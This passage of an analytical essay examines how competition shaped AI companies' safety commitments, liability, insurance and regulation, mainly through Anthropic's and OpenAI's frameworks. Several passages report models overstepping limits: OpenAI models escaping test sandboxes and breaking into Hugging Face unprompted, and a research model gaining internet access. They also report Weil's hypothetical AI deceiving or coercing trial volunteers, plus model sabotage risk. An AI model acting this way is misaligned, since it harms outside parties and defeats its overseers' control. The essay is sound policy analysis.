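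El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by facts such as age, sex, education and income instead of by short biographies. The models again became more persuasive, and misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased. On average, however, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Which problems appear therefore seems to depend on the audience.

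Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou did not train any model on real people's choices, and they point out that real customers might know enough to punish false claims. A buyer who finds that a case advertised as silicone is plastic can return it and leave a bad review.

The study is better evidence about training for approval than about competition. The number of rival companies never changed, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model in the same way. The researchers also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so further training of any kind could have caused some of the change.

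Companies can restrict this sort of training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the job that used election material. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

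## What AI companies have done with their safety commitments

Most leading AI developers publish their safety rules, and many keep old versions online, so anyone can see how their promises changed as the companies competed. Some of the first promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

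In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also have scored zero, so these figures measure disclosure better than conduct. They come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether competition made any company less likely to keep its commitments. But all 16 companies had competitors and their scores varied widely, so competition alone does not determine how a company treats its commitments.

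Safety frameworks are more specific. A developer lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and states which safeguards it needs before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. The evaluation organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

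Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if the safeguards they required were not ready. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the rule would force its own staff to build safeguards early and that other companies would copy it. It had also hoped that a model reaching a dangerous level would give it evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act. It expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

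Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always contained an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund describe how that exception grew.

| Version | When Anthropic could relax its safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
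| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The pause commitment is gone, and many of the stronger safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |

The 2023 exception required an actor that was close to malicious, but by 2024 a less careful competitor was enough. Anthropic promised that if it used the wider exception, it would press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the pause commitment was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

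Anthropic also made smaller changes, which it lists in a public log. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state, and the change extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders.

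Version 3.0 divides the safeguards into two lists. Anthropic promises to follow the first, which includes its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" but does not promise to follow alone. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only on the second list.

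The rewrite also removed a duty that might soon have applied. Under the old rules, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which AI roughly doubles the overall rate of AI progress. However, Anthropic had already published a report on how Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and its new reports may cover similar material.

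### Anthropic's reasons for dropping it

Anthropic mainly argues that it faces a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic paused development to build safeguards while the others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards may be out of reach for any company acting alone.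 Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which calls a standard of security meant to stop the most capable states "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that its model added little to the danger even when it added a lot. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

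The main argument is stronger the less a lone pause would achieve. In Gan's scenario, restraint by one lab achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, which is far from nothing. But Gan's labs are all equally careful, so the scenario cannot test Anthropic's fear that worse companies would take its place. A pause could also serve as a warning. Williams and Freund think it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act, whereas a published report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would get less attention.

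### Promises that depend on rivals

Three of the promises in version 3.0, set out in its Appendix A, depend on what rival developers do. Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Time magazine reported that the promise about a clear lead means delaying development if Anthropic's leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own, provided the cost is comparable.

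The promises to follow others have one advantage over an unconditional pause, which is that they can give rivals a reason to hold back. In the two-firm game, a firm can restrain its rival by matching it if the game repeats, but not by being careful whatever the rival does. However, if every developer starts with low standards and promises to raise them when the others do, they can all keep their promises without anyone raising standards. The promise about having a clear lead could solve this by making one company go first, but no company has a clear lead in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

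Matching also requires rivals to see each other's safeguards, and companies keep many security measures secret for good reason.

Three smaller revisions followed, none of which restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, effective 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

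### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The rewritten *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of danger. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

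The 2025 version added a clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
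- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition would still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. It might also easily conclude that this adds little risk, because anyone planning an attack could already use the rival's model. If three more companies reasoned the same way, one careless developer would have led four others to lower their safeguards almost to its own level. The condition does stop two companies that both follow it from endlessly undercutting each other, because they cannot both have the stronger safeguards.

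Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach, and it used the framework's danger levels for a release in September. But the company is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so the clause may change.

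### Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other protective steps, if a model might reach a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This made its commitment conditional a year before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

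Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk the company could not reduce. A risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's product already posed might not qualify. The promise therefore depends partly on what rivals have released, though it does not mention them.

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each published a framework under which competitors' behaviour could affect its own obligations. They may have copied one another, or they may have responded separately to the same pressure, as Dubach suggested of their safety policies in general.

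### Military customers

The companies also relaxed rules about who could use their models and for what. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. Later that year Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, and Anthropic began supplying its models to intelligence and defence agencies through a partnership with Palantir. In February 2025 Google withdrew a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Future of Life Institute reports that by 2026 all four were seeking defence partnerships.

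These reversals bear directly on whom AI serves, because the military pays and the people it targets have no say. Reviewers for the institute criticised Anthropic over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He argued that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had kept the final decision.

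Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately and said that it contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep an ethical rule even when it loses a contract by doing so, but OpenAI's agreement suggests that a refusal may change little when a competitor is ready to take the work. How little depends on whether OpenAI's limits are as strict in practice.

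A company that works with the armed forces has not necessarily lowered its ethical standards. Many people think companies in democracies should help defend their countries, and Google's leaders gave this as a reason for the 2025 change. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI, which is between countries as well as companies.

### An outside scorecard

The most detailed comparison of companies' safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. For its Summer 2026 index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies answered its questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about on an absolute scale, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

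| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column covers preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

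The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. Some made the promises depend on competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

The institute's views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call, which the institute organised, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Another covers a company's positions on AI laws. Two companies with identical tests and safeguards could get different grades because they disagree about policy. The institute also has to assume that companies' official statements are true, and it cannot see important practices such as how well they guard their models. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than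 the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the published documents.

Companies in the same market received very different scores, as they did in the study of the White House commitments. Anthropic's score was about four times xAI's. Competition could lower every company's standards and still leave wide gaps between them, but the gaps show that owners and managers have choices.

### What changed in practice

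Williams and Freund found that Anthropic weakened its commitment to add stronger safeguards later in version 3.0 of its safety policy, but lowered none of its existing ones. It kept its filters against dangerous requests, its access controls and its security measures. Williams and Freund viewed the update rather negatively at first, but became more positive after studying it, mainly because of two new kinds of document.

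Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. By early April 2026 it had achieved two of them, including the launch of research projects on unusually strong security. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. The reports also cover models that only staff can use, if those pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Williams and Freund say that no other frontier developer provides this in a structured way, but that Anthropic still chooses the goals, judges the results and decides what to leave out. Anthropic must get outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a lot from the report.

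OpenAI is the clearest example of a company going beyond what it promised. In the summer of 2026, its models escaped from the isolated systems where it was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

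On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and a new monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

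OpenAI's pause in some of its training fits poorly with the simplest race models, in which a firm with close competitors does not slow down alone. Earlier in the year, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic had each endorsed the option of a pause only if several companies in several countries agreed to stop together. OpenAI paused without any such agreement. Anthropic did not follow, and told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

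The restraint did not last long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was the first to reach the Critical level. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections. The framework did not forbid this, since it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself considers adequate. But OpenAI said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and on 18 August it still described the update as future work.

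OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

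OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce safety documents before it continues any frontier training run of this kind, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

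The two pauses lasted less than a month combined, and both came after something had gone wrong. They are strong evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition, but weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

Other evidence suggests that some practices got worse. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones, and that people familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. It argued in a framework published that month that more frequent releases required tests that could keep up. Faster tests may be just as good, but nobody outside the company can easily check whether they are.

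In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation it had promised to publish for major models. It called the release experimental and published a first version of the documentation about three weeks later. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

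The record therefore shows companies' promises more clearly than their practice. Several companies have given themselves more freedom to proceed, while some of their safeguards have become stronger. But more capable models need stronger safeguards, so a company can do more every year and still fall further short of what its models require.

### Did competition cause the weaker promises?

The companies often blame competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI's leaders similarly argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and described their own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

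This is direct testimony, but the people giving it have reasons to blame their rivals. An executive who wants more revenue looks better blaming competition than admitting that motive. The explanation also supports the companies' case for rules that would bind everyone else.

Anthropic also argues that some of its old promises had become impossible to keep. That explains why it could not promise every safeguard, but not why it dropped its promise to pause. Pausing requires no new technology, and the promise was meant for exactly the case in which safeguards were not ready. Anthropic judged that it would lose too much by waiting for them. Some of that loss would come from rivals taking its customers and its place at the frontier. The rest would occur even without rivals, because even a monopolist loses income when it delays a product.

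If the only problem had been that Anthropic could not keep its old promises, it could also have replaced them with strict ones that it could keep. Williams and Freund suggest setting minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. These measures would have cost relatively little, but Anthropic did not include them.

Better knowledge of the risks explains some changes. Anthropic added a category for models that might sabotage the training of their successors. OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement separately and moved political persuasion to a different set of rules. A company that is learning should tighten some rules and loosen others, as happened with the definitions. But learning does not easily explain weaker promises to stop. Anthropic says it can no longer argue strongly that its models pose little biological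 risk, which is a reason for more caution.

Demands from government customers are a good explanation for the military reversals, since the armed forces are large buyers and would not pay for models they were forbidden to use. These demands explain the end of the pause commitment less well. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover what soldiers may do with Claude, so weakening it would have given the Pentagon little. Anthropic did publish version 3.0 of the policy on the day that Amodei met the US defence secretary to discuss the Pentagon's demand, which suggests a connection, but the company refused that demand within days.

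The effects of weak regulation are hard to separate from those of competition. Anthropic had hoped that governments would require similar safeguards from every company, but they did not, so careful companies remained at a disadvantage. New laws may even have encouraged vaguer promises, because a company that faces a penalty for breaking its published rules has a reason to publish weaker ones. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep a separate document for legal compliance.

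The timing of changes gives some indication of why companies weaken their promises. If rivals' moves were the immediate cause, promises should weaken soon after a competitor releases a better model or drops a safeguard. If the burden of keeping a promise was the cause, they should weaken as a company's own models approach the point where the promise would apply. Anthropic's record fits the second pattern better. It narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard, and it replaced the threshold for automated research two weeks after saying it could barely rule out having reached that threshold. Its pause commitment lasted through more than two years of fierce competition, and for most of that time the company had little prospect of having to pause.

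Competition may still be partly to blame, because rivals affect how much a company loses by pausing. Internal documents could show how much competition mattered. If Anthropic's directors weighed a delay against the customers they expected to lose to OpenAI or Google, it mattered directly. If they mainly discussed the income they would forgo, or engineers' advice that nobody could build the safeguards in time, a company without rivals might have made the same decision. Drafts would also show whether the rewrite began before the dispute with the Pentagon. A rule requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same point would provide another test. If Anthropic still resisted a binding pause under that rule, its argument about rivals would look much weaker.

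## Whether liability, regulation or agreements can correct the incentives

Each remedy changes only some incentives. For example, a rule binding every frontier developer would not help a patient whose insurer uses a bad claims program, and making insurers compensate such patients would not slow the race between developers. The results of a remedy are therefore also evidence about what caused the problem.

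### Making companies pay for the harm they cause

Liability works much like Pigou's tax, except that a court sets the amount after the harm has happened and the victim receives the money. The government doesn't have to know which precaution is best, because a developer that has to pay for every loss it causes outsiders gains from any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, even if no customer would pay for it.

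This works only if victims sue and win. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay a tenth of the harm. The insurer in the invented example would keep its cheap claims tool unless more than 43% of wrongly denied patients recovered their full losses. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts can correct for this by multiplying damages, so a company that pays only one victim in ten would pay that victim ten times the loss. A court would have to estimate how many victims never sued, which is hard when many don't know that software was involved.

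Victims also have to prove what caused the harm, and the company usually holds the evidence. A revised European Union directive on product liability makes this easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Anyone injured can claim compensation, whether or not they bought the product. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help a job applicant rejected by an AI system.

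American courts may soon have to decide who pays when a model breaks into another company's systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously, and a California law, AB 316, has barred that defence since January 2026. Duball also cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing and that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. Such emails could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

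Developers are aware of the legal danger. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", although companies list almost every risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

### Harm larger than the company can pay for

A company cannot pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a firm facing losses larger than its assets takes too little care, and that the type of liability matters. Suppose a firm worth $4 billion has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $60 million precaution would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $100 million in harm, so it is worth buying.

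Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The precaution reduces its chance of losing $4 billion by one percentage point, which is worth $40 million, so the firm does not buy it. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it was careless. Buying the precaution then removes the whole 2% chance of losing $4 billion, which is worth $80 million, so the firm buys it. If the firm were worth only $2 billion, it would not buy the precaution under either rule. Negligence also requires a court to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

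For the largest disasters, a company's value matters more than the rule. In the earlier example, a developer worth $200 billion would refuse to spend $1 billion a year to remove a 0.1% yearly risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. At that value, the same risk would cost its owners an average of $1.75 billion a year, more than the $1 billion needed to remove it. A developer therefore has more reason to be careful as its value rises. But Anthropic's owners would still refuse to spend $2 billion a year, even though the precautions would prevent an average of $10 billion a year in harm.

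Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts charge for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Those who fall ill can sue, but only over limited injuries, while a system that does this might cause a catastrophe if it had more power.

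The table applies the idea to the developer worth $200 billion. It assumes that the $1 billion precautions would also prevent the smaller accidents, and that the court sets the award so that the company expects to pay the full $10 billion of average yearly harm.

| Chance of a smaller accident each year | Award needed | Most the company can pay | Average yearly cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
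| 10% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $200 billion | $0.2 billion |

The company buys the precautions in the first two cases but not in the last, even counting the $0.2 billion a year that its owners already stand to lose in the catastrophe itself. Weil's remedy therefore depends on there being some warning of the danger. It also depends on the smaller accident and the catastrophe having the same cause, because otherwise a developer could prevent the accident without reducing the larger danger.

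Existing American law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. If volunteers in the drug trial lost $20 million, an award of $100 billion would be 5,000 times their compensation. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would require neither.

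### What insurers have done

Insurance premiums could make a firm pay now for the risk of distant harm. An insurer that inspects its customers can charge careful ones less, as a fire insurer does for buildings with sprinklers. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they cannot, it can make matters worse, because a fully insured firm pays the same premium however it behaves.

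Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

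An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one faulty model. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, and that assumption fails when thousands of businesses rent the same model.

The largest developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims instead.

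Narrower cover is becoming more common. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents against its own safety standard before it arranges cover, and the voice-software company ElevenLabs announced such a policy in February 2026. These policies resemble the fire insurer's discount, but they mostly cover mistakes that customers would notice anyway.

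Exclusions could help outsiders indirectly. A supermarket that has to pay discrimination claims itself has more reason to ask how its hiring program treats applicants. But if the supermarket goes bankrupt, the applicants may receive nothing.

The American nuclear industry covers larger losses by pooling them. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. A similar pool for frontier developers would make each help pay for its rivals' accidents, which might encourage them to share safety methods. But the nuclear scheme caps what the industry owes, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

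### Rules in California and Europe

Shavell pointed out in 1984 that safety regulation has an advantage over liability when firms cannot pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit, but a disadvantage when firms know far more than the regulator. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. California and the European Union have tried to address the regulator's lack of knowledge by letting developers write their own safety rules and then holding them to those rules.

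California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding whether or not they sign the code.

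| | California's SB 53 | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | The company must publish one and follow it | The company must write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
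| When to stop | The company decides | The company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria |
| Outside testing | The company must disclose how far it used outside assessors | Required, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

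California's $1 million penalty is tiny for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, which would take in that much in about ten minutes. A 3% European fine would cost the same developer $1.5 billion. But even a large fine only encourages a company to keep the promises it makes, and doesn't give it a reason to make strong ones.

The early evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks became more complete as the legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws changed what companies publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability High, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its operators. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary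 only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, they benefit from such ambiguity. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Reporting rules also have gaps. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It separately covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Some of the break-ins of summer 2026 may fit neither description. Ziosi lists better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still needs.

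Most leading developers signed the European code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission could not fine general-purpose AI developers until August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the threat of a fine changes their conduct.

Both sets of rules could reduce the pressure to cut corners because they apply to several competitors. They do much less about everyday harm to outsiders. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A claims tool that delays 300 operations would not normally meet this definition.

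Duball notes that American states have focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. California's privacy regulator has made rules for businesses that use software to make important decisions about jobs, housing, credit or health care without meaningful human involvement. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out or appeal to a human. Unlike SB 53, these rules give some power to affected third parties.

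### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The accord is almost certainly the same document as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities that Londoño welcomed, since Duball uses that name for an agreement with the same six companies and four points.

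*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement under which each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

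The accord is less than 400 words long and has no stated way to hold a company liable for a breach, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Microsoft did not sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to.

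In the two-firm game, an accord like this leaves the payoffs almost unchanged, because a company that rushes faces no penalty. Gan reaches the same conclusion about speed. Audits could still help companies that want to cooperate. If outside auditors reliably showed when a rival had cut corners, the others could respond, as the repeated game requires. Public promises can also gain some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers.

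The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have now agreed to set up the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The commitments are still voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

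### Who chooses the auditor

Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as drivers in New York choose who tests their exhaust. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so tighter standards would probably bring it business, but evidence from other industries supports the concern.

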